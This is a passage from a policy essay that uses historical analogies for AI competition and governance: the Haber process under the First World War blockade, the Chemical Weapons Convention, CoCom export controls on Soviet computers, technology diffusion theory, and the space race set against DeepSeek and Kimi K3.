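Germany's generals had planned for a short war. In Berlin in the autumn of 1914, Bosch had to explain to senior officers that explosives required nitric acid. On 8 December the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, which closed the route from Chile. In January 1915 BASF agreed to a huge expansion with a subsidy of 6 million marks, and it began making concentrated nitric acid that May.

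Replacing all the nitrogen Germany had bought from Chile took much longer. By the start of 1917, Oppau was making close to 250 tons of ammonia a day, which contained about two-thirds of that amount. Production could exceed the Chilean figure only after a second plant opened at Leuna that April, more than two years after the route from Chile closed. By the end of the war, the two plants were making 650 tons a day.

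Bastias Saavedra, in *Nitrate Production in Latin America*, repeats a claim that Germany would have lost by 1915 without synthetic nitrogen. Whether that is true depends partly on how much nitrate the Germans captured at Antwerp. Travis puts it at over 20,000 tons, while *Nitrogen, its fixation, its uses in peace and war* (1920), an article in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, gives 400,000. German explosives makers needed about 20,000 tons in November 1914 alone. At that rate, Travis's figure is about a month's supply, while 400,000 tons would have lasted well into 1916. The smaller figure fits better with the alarm in Berlin that autumn. But even if it is right, the Haber process alone didn't keep Germany in the war. In 1918 BASF, which ran the Haber process, made 140 tons of nitric acid a day, while the chemical company Hoechst made 375, largely from cyanamide.

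### Whether the blockade produced the substitute

The Oppau plant had been running for 15 months when the route from Chile closed, so the blockade can't explain the invention. Chemists had been trying to fix nitrogen since the 1890s, partly because they feared that Chile's deposits would run out. In 1903 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald added a military reason, warning that a power able to stop Chile's exports could leave its enemy almost incapable of fighting.

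The blockade may not have increased Oppau's output by much at first. Before the war, BASF had planned to make 130,000 tons of ammonium sulphate fertiliser a year there by the end of 1915, which would have taken about 90 tons of ammonia a day. In January 1916 the plant was making about 80 tons a day. But the war diverted the ammonia into explosives, and it later brought the orders and subsidies that enabled BASF to build Leuna in under a year.

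Britain had the skills to investigate the Haber process but little need to hurry, because it could still buy Chilean nitrate. By the Armistice it had laid little more than the foundations of its own plant. Austria-Hungary lost its nitrate imports, as Germany did, but had no large industry to expand. Its extra cyanamide didn't make up for the lost imports, and it apparently relied on Germany for explosives. Germany could build quickly because, according to the 1920 article, it had successful plants and knew "every technical detail" of them.

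Outsiders were slow to recognise that Germany could make its own nitric acid. *The Pressure of the Naval Blockade*, an article in New Zealand's *Dominion* newspaper, reported in November 1915 that British scientists doubted Germany's claim to have plenty of nitrates. By then, BASF had been making nitric acid for six months.

### A Haber process for chips

Wartime nitrates and modern chips both fit Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic. The closest Chinese equivalent of the Haber process would be a factory that made competitive AI chips in quantity without ASML's machines or TSMC's help. It wouldn't need a large market share at first. German output from the Haber process grew about thirtyfold between 1913 and 1918, so Huawei's small output does not prove that the controls will hold.

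Huawei has a harder job than BASF did, though. BASF needed nothing from Chile to build Leuna, whereas Chinese companies have equipped their chip factories largely with imported machines. Chips also keep improving, while nitric acid stayed the same throughout the war, so a Chinese factory that learns to make today's best chip may be making an outdated one by the time it reaches full production.

Clusters of weaker chips are more like the cyanamide process. Child (1925), in *Recent Progress in Nitrogen Fixation*, reports that this process used nearly four times as much electricity per ton of nitrogen as the Haber process did with hydrogen made from coke and steam. Germany used it heavily anyway, because the factories already worked. A country with plenty of electricity can similarly use inefficient chips for years.

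The German case suggests that controls are most likely to backfire once the target country has a complete production line working at commercial scale, because tighter controls would then give it the guaranteed customers and state money to expand. A laboratory prototype is a much weaker sign that controls will backfire, since even BASF took four years to get from Haber's laboratory to the plant at Oppau. But as Ostwald's warning shows, the threat of being cut off can start the search for a substitute long before anyone imposes controls, and China has been expecting tighter chip controls for years.

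### What the victors couldn't take

The Treaty of Versailles gave the Allies the use of German patents. Gannon's *La refondation de l'industrie chimique française de l'azote* (2021) recounts how French missions to BASF's plants met passive resistance and failed to acquire the *tours de main*, the practical skills needed to run the process. On 11 November 1919 the French government signed a contract with Bosch, agreeing to pay BASF 5 million francs, plus a royalty on the nitrogen produced, for this know-how and the help of German engineers.

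France still had to wait until about 1927 for ammonia from its new state plant at Toulouse. Most of the delay seems to have been political. Llopart (2021) explains in *The French Nitrogen Industry during the Interwar Period* that French manufacturers refused to take on the patents, and parliament created a state company only in 1924. Some firms preferred a French process invented by Georges Claude. The contract is therefore better evidence of the value of know-how than the delay, because France paid for that know-how even though it had the legal right to use the patents and its troops occupied the area around Oppau.

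The United States had learned a similar lesson during the war. In October 1917 it began building Nitrate Plant No. 1 in Alabama, using a version of the process that the General Chemical Company had developed to avoid Haber's patents. Nobody in America had run a large plant of this kind, and to save time the builders skipped the usual trial of a single full-sized unit. The plant cost about $13 million and, according to Child, never operated satisfactorily. Engineers with experience of a large cyanamide works designed the nearby Plant No. 2, which used the cyanamide process and passed its tests in 1919. Plant No. 1 shows how inexperience can hamper a project, but it didn't test whether someone could have built a plant from the German patents alone.

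General Chemical learned from its failure. Its successor plant at Syracuse, New York, started up in August 1921, less than four years after work began in Alabama. Travis (2021) adds in *First Steps* that the company had help from a British firm, whose investigators had taken catalyst samples from Oppau. American officers had probably taken some too.

In Italy, Luigi Casale developed a rival process that worked at up to 850 atmospheres and converted two or three times as much of the gas into ammonia as BASF's did. Francisci and Travis argue that BASF's refusal to license its process forced others to innovate. That is probably true of the firms that bought Casale's process, but Casale began work around 1917, when an Italian could hardly have bought a licence from an enemy company. BASF's know-how protected its lead for some years, but its refusal to sell gave its competitors a market.

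A thief who copies an AI model's weights, its trained parameters, can run it without such know-how, as if the French could have carried off the Oppau plant in working order and needed only to supply the electricity. Training the next model is closer to what France was attempting, because it depends on know-how. A company could therefore lose its best model to theft and still have the staff to build a better one. Securing the weights protects the current model, while keeping researchers from leaving protects the ability to build the next, and a government that wants to preserve a lead needs to do both.

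### How the chemical weapons treaty works

In April 1915 German troops released chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical, as a weapon at Ypres. In September 1921 fertiliser in a warehouse at Oppau blew up while workers were loosening it with explosives, as they routinely did, killing more than 500 people, according to BASF's *1921 / Explosion in Oppau*. A weapons ban would have covered the attack at Ypres, but preventing the accident at Oppau required better safety rules.

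The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans production and possession too. Under its general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling shells. The quantities matter because inspectors can't see intentions, and a waterworks with a hundred times more chlorine than it could use would have to explain why.

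The convention also puts certain chemicals into three lists, which largely determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go. The strictest list covers agents such as sarin, which have hardly any civilian use, while the loosest covers chemicals such as phosgene, which factories use in bulk to make plastics. Chlorine isn't on any of the lists, as *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* points out, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. Governments can therefore concentrate inspections on the most worrying chemicals without allowing others to be used as weapons.

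By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, though some may have hidden other stockpiles. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of security agreements for lessons about AI, cites Syria, which used chemical weapons, failed to comply with inspections and lost some of its rights as a member. The treaty also had an advantage that an AI agreement might lack, because many generals doubted that gas was worth keeping and their armies lost fairly little by giving it up.

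### Governing AI by purpose

The argument for treating AI in the same way starts from its many uses. Banning a model because it can write phishing campaigns would also stop people from using it to write legal briefs. A ban on fraud, or on designing nerve agents, would allow the legitimate uses and also apply to models that nobody has built yet. Governments wouldn't have to take over a valuable civilian industry, as some had wanted to do with convertible airliners. Standfield (2021), in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention*, recommends the treaty as a guide for arms control in space for similar reasons, since it has already dealt with definitions, verification, dual-use technology and the role of industry.

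But users set a general model's purpose after its release. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare AI with electricity and think AI's general usefulness makes it hard to control. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double edged tech* doubts that chemical and biological weapons agreements could assess such a technology. European lawmakers faced this problem with the AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. The final law kept that approach but added duties for developers of general-purpose models.

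Inspectors also learn much less from quantity with AI than with chemicals. A waterworks with too much chlorine looks suspicious, but a criminal can use the same copy of a model as everyone else, so someone has to look at the requests. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests and refuse some of them, much as a chemical supplier can ask why a customer wants an ingredient for mustard gas. Nobody can screen requests to an open-weight model running on a stranger's hardware. Courts can still punish the user, but perhaps only after an attack.

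Tests of dangerous abilities could serve part of the purpose of the convention's lists by showing which models need stricter rules before release. They would be less reliable than a chemical analysis because a published model, unlike a chemical such as sarin, can gain abilities through further training that its testers never saw.

A purpose-based treaty would work best for governments and for companies that host their own models, because inspectors can find them and they have something to lose. For an open-weight model that could help someone make a weapon, the decision to publish matters more than any later rule about its use. Governments would need separate safety rules for unintended harm from AI systems.

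## Early computers, export controls and the speed of adoption

Like chemicals, computers have both civilian and military uses, and they are AI's closest technical ancestor, since an AI model is a computer program. Governments paid for many early computers for use in war, but the largest benefits came decades later, when ordinary businesses learned to use them. Jeffrey Ding, who developed the theory of strategic assets with Allan Dafoe, argues from such history that great powers gain more from spreading a technology through their economies than from inventing it. The Soviet Union had to copy American computers under a Western embargo, and its experience is the nearest precedent for today's chip controls.

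### From air defence to the office

Britain's Colossus machines helped break German teleprinter ciphers from 1944. The US Army commissioned another early computer, ENIAC, to calculate artillery firing tables, though its builders finished it only after the war. In the 1950s, the US Air Force built an air-defence network called SAGE, in which computers did the work of Dowding's filter room and combined reports from radars across the country.

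SAGE had to deal with low-flying bombers that radar might not detect until they were close. Slayton (2020), in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that SAGE's computers, unlike others of the time, responded instantly to their operators. An operator could point a light gun at an aircraft on the screen and get its speed and direction.

Missiles soon replaced bombers as the main threat, but people kept the idea of working directly with a computer. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider took charge of a Pentagon research office in 1962 and funded work on graphical displays and on the networking that eventually led to the Internet. The economic benefits took longer to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, half a century after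 ENIAC.

### Three attempts to catch up or get ahead

Governments tried to hurry this process with large programmes of their own:

| Programme | Dates | Cost | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryad, Soviet Union and allies | In production from 1972 | At least 7,000 person-years to develop one East German model | A family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360 |
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–92 | About ¥54 billion ($400 million) | Computers that could reason and understand ordinary language |
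| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | From 1983, planned for ten years | $1 billion | Machine intelligence for the armed forces |

IBM announced System/360 in 1964 as a range of computers, large and small, that could run the same programs. Soviet computers lacked this compatibility. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), users modified them so freely that a program written for one machine might not run on another of the same model. Copying IBM offered the Soviet Union a proven design and a large stock of finished software. The official history dates the decision to copy IBM to December 1969, but Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reports that a senior Soviet official had leaked it at least five years earlier.

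A Soviet planner had hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 Ryad computers would be built in 1971–75, but the Soviet Union and its allies built about 1,700, mostly small ones. Good circuits were scarce, and the armed forces had first choice of them. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) adds that adapting IBM's operating system took about as long as IBM had needed to write it. The commands stayed in English, so some Soviet operators needed a dictionary.

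Soviet customers also got little use out of the computers they had. Another CIA memorandum said that some machines stood idle for months because nobody could program them. In 1977 the CIA reported that Soviet computers ran for 11 or 12 hours a day, when Western companies thought 16 to 18 necessary to justify the expense, and needed two and a half to three times as many staff as Western ones. It expected fewer than 5 percent of Soviet industrial enterprises to have a Ryad by 1980. The Soviet Union had copied IBM's design without IBM's training, maintenance and customer support.

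Japan's trade ministry tried to leap ahead of IBM by funding parallel computers designed for logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. The researchers built these computers, but understanding everyday language proved much harder than applying rules. By 1992 ordinary computers had also become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted a specialised machine, and the ministry gave the software away.

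Partly in response to Japan, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, promised a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the navy manage battles. According to Horowitz and Kahn's *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, computer scientists called the programme unrealistic from the start. DARPA's work on AI did lead to a planning program that helped organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War, but the grander promises depended on abilities that nobody yet knew how to give a machine. The failure to meet them put funders off AI for years, and they abandoned promising research along with the rest.

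Modern AI grew out of a different approach, neural networks, running on chips that Nvidia had developed for video games. A planner in 1983 would have had little reason to put money into games. This is an argument for relying on a broad computer industry rather than a single government program, though DARPA's earlier investment in networking was hugely successful.

### What CoCom did

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, eventually 17, met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and members could ask for exceptions. It closed in 1994.

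*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025) draws three lessons from CoCom for the controls on China: controls expand, leak, and strain alliances.

CoCom's restrictions grew partly because officials found it hard to separate the Soviet economy from the Soviet armed forces. In 1976 a Pentagon study, the Bucy Report, argued for controlling the know-how behind products as well as the products. It also called for restricting widely used commercial computers, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. In the 1980s the Pentagon still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

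The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of restricted technology behind a "high fence". In October 2023 it extended its licensing rules for chips to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need. Some of this expansion was sensible because Chinese companies were getting around the earlier rules, and a fixed limit on a technology that improves every year soon restricts the wrong things.

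CoCom's export controls leaked heavily. By the early 1980s, the KGB had about 1,000 officers around the world stealing technology, some 60 of them at the consulate near Silicon Valley. Western companies also broke the rules. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets milling equipment that made submarine propellers quieter. Toshiba had refused to sell until it learned that French companies were selling similar machines.

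The worst quarrel between the allies began after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies helping to build a Soviet pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said that a friend had deeply wounded her country, and European governments told their companies to carry out their contracts anyway. Yet trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded a tenth of the CoCom members' total. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so giving up sales to China would cost them far more.

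### How much the embargo held the Soviets back

Supporters of export controls can point out that the Soviet Union never caught up. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years in memory chips and more than ten in high-performance disk storage, and forecast that it would grow. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that America was about two to five years ahead in electronics, partly because of the controls. The economist Philip Hanson, who had no stake in the controls, concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology.

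Documents from a Soviet defector provide indirect support. The Pentagon used them to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to make the losses look serious. But if the technology the Soviets acquired narrowed the gap by about six years, the technology that CoCom kept from them would have narrowed it further.

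The main counterargument is that the Soviets often failed to use what they got. They bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that was already falling out of use. The Japanese company handed over the factory in December 1976, the year it stopped making plated-wire memory. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were poor. The CIA listed other causes of the Soviet lag, most of them domestic. Managers had to meet quotas and gained little by taking risks, secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and officials feared that people would use computers against the state.

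East Germany faced the same embargo and the same sort of planning, and did better. Its Ryad computer was reliable and could run IBM's operating system unmodified. The CIA thought this success probably came from close cooperation with West German manufacturers. The East Germans had good engineers, but they also had better access to the technology that CoCom was trying to withhold, so their success doesn't prove that skill mattered more than the embargo.

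The embargo therefore probably slowed Soviet progress in some technologies, though the country's economic system seems to have slowed it more. Lind and Mastanduno infer that controls will work less well against China, whose companies are good at absorbing foreign technology. This is true of technology that gets past the controls, but a country that can make good use of every chip also loses more for each chip it can't get. Like Villasenor, they suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation, but nobody knows how much further DeepSeek would have got with all the chips it wanted.

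### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power by raising productivity across a whole economy. In his view, the country that gains most need not be the inventor, but it must have enough ordinary engineers and technicians to adapt the technology to thousands of uses. In the 1980s, Japan made excellent chips, and its Fifth Generation computer project worried US officials. But Ding and Dafoe (2023) calculate in *Engines of power* that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per head as Japan from 2000 to 2005.

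*Engines of power* applies the idea to armed forces, with electricity as the test case. Popular writers in the late nineteenth century expected electric death rays, but armies and navies instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and electric controls for guns, which most of them took decades to adopt fully. Electricity also raised factory output, which helped the Allies outproduce their enemies in the Second World War.

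Armed services depended on civilian industry for all this. Before the First World War, American electricians could earn about $100 a month in civilian jobs, while the army paid a sergeant with similar skills about $40. The army had built its coastal defences around direct current but eventually switched to alternating current because commercial utilities used it.

The main comparison is between Britain and Russia. The Russian military had advanced electric mines, and it jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and its electricity output per head didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At Tannenberg in 1914, Russian forces lacked both equipment and people trained to encrypt messages, so the Germans could read their marching orders.

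Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test two other explanations for Russia's lag behind Britain: that Russia was poor, and that its officers disliked new technology. Submarines need a few specialists but no electrified economy, and Russia came much closer to Britain in this area, with 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and some designs as good as any abroad. This makes hostile officers an unlikely explanation. The comparison does less to rule out poverty, because a poor state can concentrate its money on 18 submarines but not on a whole electrical industry.

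Ding and Dafoe conclude that AI may strengthen the countries that are already ahead. Horowitz had suggested instead that commercial AI would spread quickly to armed forces everywhere and narrow the gaps between them. Copies of a model can spread quickly, as he says, but a ministry that downloads one still has to work out how to use it, just as an army that bought one dynamo still had to electrify.

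### Testing the theory on AI

If Ding is right, a country should gain little just from being the first to build a new model. The short lags of 2026 fit this view. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind the frontier, so a factory that can't use the leader's newest model can soon download one nearly as good. Having staff who can put the model to work will usually matter more to the factory than getting it four months earlier. Hacking is an exception, because a lead of a few weeks may be enough for an attacker.

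The theory also predicts a delay of decades. Ding and Dafoe date the present wave of AI from the early 2010s and, on electricity's timetable, expect its full military effects around the 2050s. Output per hour worked is the natural measure of progress, but early gains can be hard to detect in it. If AI doubles the speed of tasks that take up 5 percent of all working hours, the same output needs 2.5 percent fewer hours, which raises output per hour by about 2.6 percent. Spread over five years, that is half a percentage point a year, and a mild recession or a change in energy prices could hide it. Weak productivity figures in 2026 would therefore be consistent both with a technology in its early years and with one that will never have much effect.

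Counting users doesn't settle the matter either, because a clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts the same as an engineer who has redesigned a production line around AI. Following the same firms for several years would give better evidence, by showing whether those that retrained staff and changed how they work pulled ahead of those that only bought subscriptions.

### Wide use, narrow controls

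The resulting policy advice is to invest in diffusion and keep export controls narrow. Ding and Dafoe want armed services to draw on a broad pool of engineers who can adapt general models to particular jobs, which they think matters more than having star researchers. Lind and Mastanduno want the US government to restrict only items with a direct and significant military use, because allies will enforce a short list more willingly.

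They advise against reviving a formal CoCom, which would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides. But CoCom's decisions bound all its members at once. When the United States announced its chip controls before its partners did, Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile chips and chipmaking machines. Governments could agree to announce controls on the same day without creating a new organisation.

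The two halves of the prescription fit together less well than they seem to. If wide use decides which country gains, a government has more reason to deny its rival whatever wide use requires. For AI, that includes the chips needed to run millions of copies of a model. The Bucy Report argued for restricting ordinary computers for much the same reason. Russia's experience with electricity also supports this reasoning. The country relied on foreign suppliers for high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments, and when the war cut off imports, its own industry couldn't replace them. Ding's theory of diffusion therefore does little to support narrow controls. The case for them rests mainly on CoCom's troubles with enforcement and allies, and on the risk that wider denial could push China towards war.

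The expected lag is the weakest part of the analogy. Computers spread slowly partly because people had to write every program, rewrite the old ones for each new machine and train staff to use them. Soviet planners never found enough programmers. Unlike early computers, an AI model can write and translate programs, explain them in Russian or Chinese and do some of the skilled work itself, and it may help to build its successor. If AI removes much of the work that slowed the spread of computers, a country that invents a better model could benefit from it within months, before rivals have copied it, and being first would matter more than Ding allows.

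Some delays came from resistance within organizations rather than a shortage of skills. The US Navy could have begun fitting its ships with radio in 1899, but took 15 years to integrate it fully because senior officers thought it threatened their authority on board. Similarly, even if an AI model could install itself overnight, someone would still have to approve it.

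## The space race and competition for prestige

If Ding is right, a country gains little merely from being the first to invent something. Governments have still spent enormous sums to be first because they wanted others to see them win. The best-known case is the race to the Moon, which began when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Commentators have since called several AI models a "Sputnik moment".

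### Racing to be seen

A prestige race is a competition in which states spend to be seen as superior, whether or not the spending makes them safer. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, distinguishes it from a security race on four points. (She is not the historian Michael Barnhart, who discussed Pearl Harbor.)

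| | Security race | Prestige race |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | To repair a military weakness | To convince others that the state ranks first |
| What states build | Whatever best counters the rival's weapons | Something exclusive, conspicuous and easy to understand |
| What starts it | A rival's military or technological investment | A spectacular success by a state of slightly lower rank, in a field on which the leader's reputation rests |
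| Who joins | Military rivals, even very unequal ones | States close together in rank |

Barnhart defines a state as having prestige if everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality. This is why the objects that states pursue for prestige have to be exclusive, visible and simple. An achievement doesn't set a state apart if many others can match it. A secret weapon can protect a country, but it doesn't add to the country's prestige because others don't know about it. If only specialists understand a feat, other people can't be sure that those around them are impressed by it.

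The leading state likes the rankings as they are, so it tends to ignore the competition until its rank seems at risk, and then it overspends. Britain was reluctant to compete for African colonies in the 1870s and 1880s. It competed wholeheartedly only after France had nearly doubled its African holdings between 1890 and 1894, although the French gains hardly threatened British security.

### What Eisenhower knew

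Sputnik met all three requirements. Nobody else had put anything into orbit, people around the world could hear its signal on their radios, and anyone could understand that the Soviet Union had done something America hadn't. The satellite was crude. It weighed 184 pounds and carried no scientific instruments, only a radio transmitter with a battery that lasted three weeks. Soviet engineers had built it in a month, putting aside a better design so they could be first.

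Sputnik's launch didn't surprise President Dwight Eisenhower, because the CIA had warned him of Soviet plans to go into space, as Ryan and Keeley recount in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017). An American army rocket could have launched a satellite as early as 1956, but Eisenhower gave priority to long-range missiles and wanted the first American satellite to look like civilian science. He may also have seen an advantage in letting the Soviets go first. Once Sputnik had flown over other countries without permission, Moscow could hardly object when American spy satellites did the same.

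Eisenhower also learned nothing new about the military balance from Sputnik. Thirty-eight days before the launch, the Soviet Union had announced a missile that could reach any part of the world, which mattered far more to American security but got much less attention in the foreign press. The United States still had hundreds of bombers and missiles, and Eisenhower said, "We still can destroy Russia."

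He responded anyway, because of foreign opinion and domestic politics. By 1960, 59 percent of French people in one survey expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science within ten years, and only 18 percent expected America to. In Washington, Senator Lyndon Johnson held highly public hearings on whether the country was prepared. One of his aides thought the issue, properly handled, would "blast the Republicans out of the water". Ordinary Americans seem to have been calmer. In a Gallup poll taken a week after the launch, only half said they were surprised that the Soviets had launched first.

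Eisenhower asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion for missiles and other defence projects, and admitted that two-thirds of it was mainly to "stabilize public opinion". His administration hurried the first American satellite launch despite scientists' warnings, and in December the rocket exploded two seconds after lift-off. Newspapers called it "Flopnik". An American satellite reached orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after the Soviet satellite that had prompted these measures. Eisenhower also created NASA, a civilian space agency, and approved the giant Saturn rocket, which had no use as a missile.

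### The missile gap

Sputnik also made it easier to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in nuclear missiles. Early in 1960, American intelligence projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In April 1960, a group of analysts reported that they could find only one operational launch site. John F. Kennedy still campaigned for president on the "missile gap".

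By September 1961, American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and a new *National Intelligence Estimate* put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The missile gap was in America's favour. The earlier forecast had been at least five times too high, a much worse error than the one British ministers made about German dreadnoughts in 1909.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) holds that the agency's estimates contributed to the alarm but did not cause it. It attributes the alarm to the impression Soviet missile tests and space flights made on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had an obvious reason to spread the blame, but the explanation is plausible, because people who had just watched the Soviets beat the United States into space were readier to believe high estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

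Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap, but he couldn't explain why without revealing that American spy planes were flying over the Soviet Union. Satellites later confirmed his doubts, but they were secret too, so they added nothing to American prestige, though they did a great deal for American security. The United States still continued its build-up and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

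### A race that America could win

In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and within days an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April, in *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked Johnson, now his vice-president, whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

The Soviets had the advantage in the next few steps in space. Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States (1961), a letter from NASA's leading rocket engineer, noted that they already had a rocket that could place 14,000 pounds of payload in orbit. NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden, wrote in *Discussion Notes* that America was trying to do in under three years of work on orbital flight what the Russians had done in seven. But he doubted that they had much of a head start on a manned Moon landing, which needed far bigger rockets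 than either country had. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, told Kennedy that Americans might land by 1966 or 1967. The Moon landing offered Kennedy the kind of fresh start that Fisher's critics said *Dreadnought* had given Germany, and he had the money to pursue it.

Space spending rose from about 1 percent of the federal budget in 1961 to over 4 percent in the mid-1960s, when defence took about 43 percent. In 1962 Kennedy told NASA's leaders, who wanted to protect other research, that he was "not that interested in space" and that everything should go toward reaching the Moon before the Russians. He would have preferred an achievement on Earth, such as turning seawater into fresh water, if he could have found one as dramatic. Americans landed in July 1969. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and by then the government had cancelled the remaining landings.

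Kennedy had also tried to turn the race into a joint project. He suggested it privately to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1961. In September 1963 he asked the United Nations why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition", and proposed going together. The Soviets had not accepted by the time Kennedy was killed two months later, and Congress then barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. The offer also weakened his own case for the programme, because Congress was funding it to beat the Russians and had little reason to spend as much on a joint mission.

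The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was more successful. Its members agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon, and not to build military bases on the Moon or claim it as territory. No one had landed on the Moon yet, so each side was giving up gains that might otherwise have gone to its rival. The treaty made losing the race less dangerous by limiting what the winner could take, but it didn't slow the race or restrict missiles and spy satellites.

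### Go and the Chinese plan

AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. On 20 July 2017 China's government issued a national AI plan with targets through 2030 (DigiChina, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, 2017). Two professors who advised the government said the matches had galvanised politicians, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank.

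Kai-Fu Lee calls Ke Jie's 2017 loss to AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment, while the Council on Foreign Relations gives that label to AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The earlier date makes more sense, because officials are unlikely to have written China's AI plan, which runs to 2030, in the two months after Ke Jie lost. AI was already part of Chinese strategy by then, so the matches probably added urgency to existing work.

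AlphaGo also reversed the roles of 1957, because the leading country succeeded and the challenger reacted. Barnhart considers this imitation, which becomes a prestige race only if the challenger then does something that makes the leader doubt its own rank. She wrote in 2022 that the lack of such an event might help explain why Washington had no national AI programme to match China's.

### DeepSeek and the Sputnik that wasn't

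On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at what seemed a tiny fraction of the cost. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told the Senate that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder recount in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026). The comparison had considerable merit, because a country close to America in rank had succeeded in a field central to America's reputation, and anyone could try the result on a phone.

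Within weeks, two think tanks rejected the comparison between DeepSeek's R1 model and Sputnik. RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* points out that DeepSeek had bought its Nvidia chips before American export controls covered them. The widely quoted $5.6 million training cost of its V3 model also left out hardware, salaries and experiments. Western companies already knew many of the techniques and could copy the rest, since DeepSeek had published its models. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that Sputnik owed little to American technology, while R1 ran on American chips. It also objects that AI advances through repeated improvement rather than a single demonstration of supremacy.

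These are good reasons to think that China hadn't overtaken America, but weaker reasons to reject the comparison. RUSI defines a Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities, and Sputnik barely qualifies by that standard. American experts thought it was crude, and the president knew that his own engineers could have launched a satellite earlier, yet the reaction was enormous. A bigger difference between R1 and Sputnik is that anyone could download R1. Three other Chinese developers also claimed similar results that month, so R1 gave China little that was exclusive.

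The gap between American and Chinese models has remained a matter of months. Epoch AI's index shows that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023. Alarm returned in July 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text models and cost 40 percent less. But Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship the month before.

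American commentators drew very different lessons from K3, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026). David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, warned against regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the researcher Gary Marcus questioned the trillion dollars that American companies were spending. Johnson's hearings had similarly tied a foreign success to an argument already under way at home.

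Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which people use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite both as proof of the race. American officials took DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that export controls were leaking and needed tightening, while Chinese state media said it showed the controls had failed. In July 2026, People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* rejected the comparison with Sputnik as Cold War thinking and credited DeepSeek to a Chinese tradition of harmony and shared benefit. This rejection is hard to take at face value because state media had earlier celebrated R1 for putting China in the lead.

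### Where the comparison breaks down

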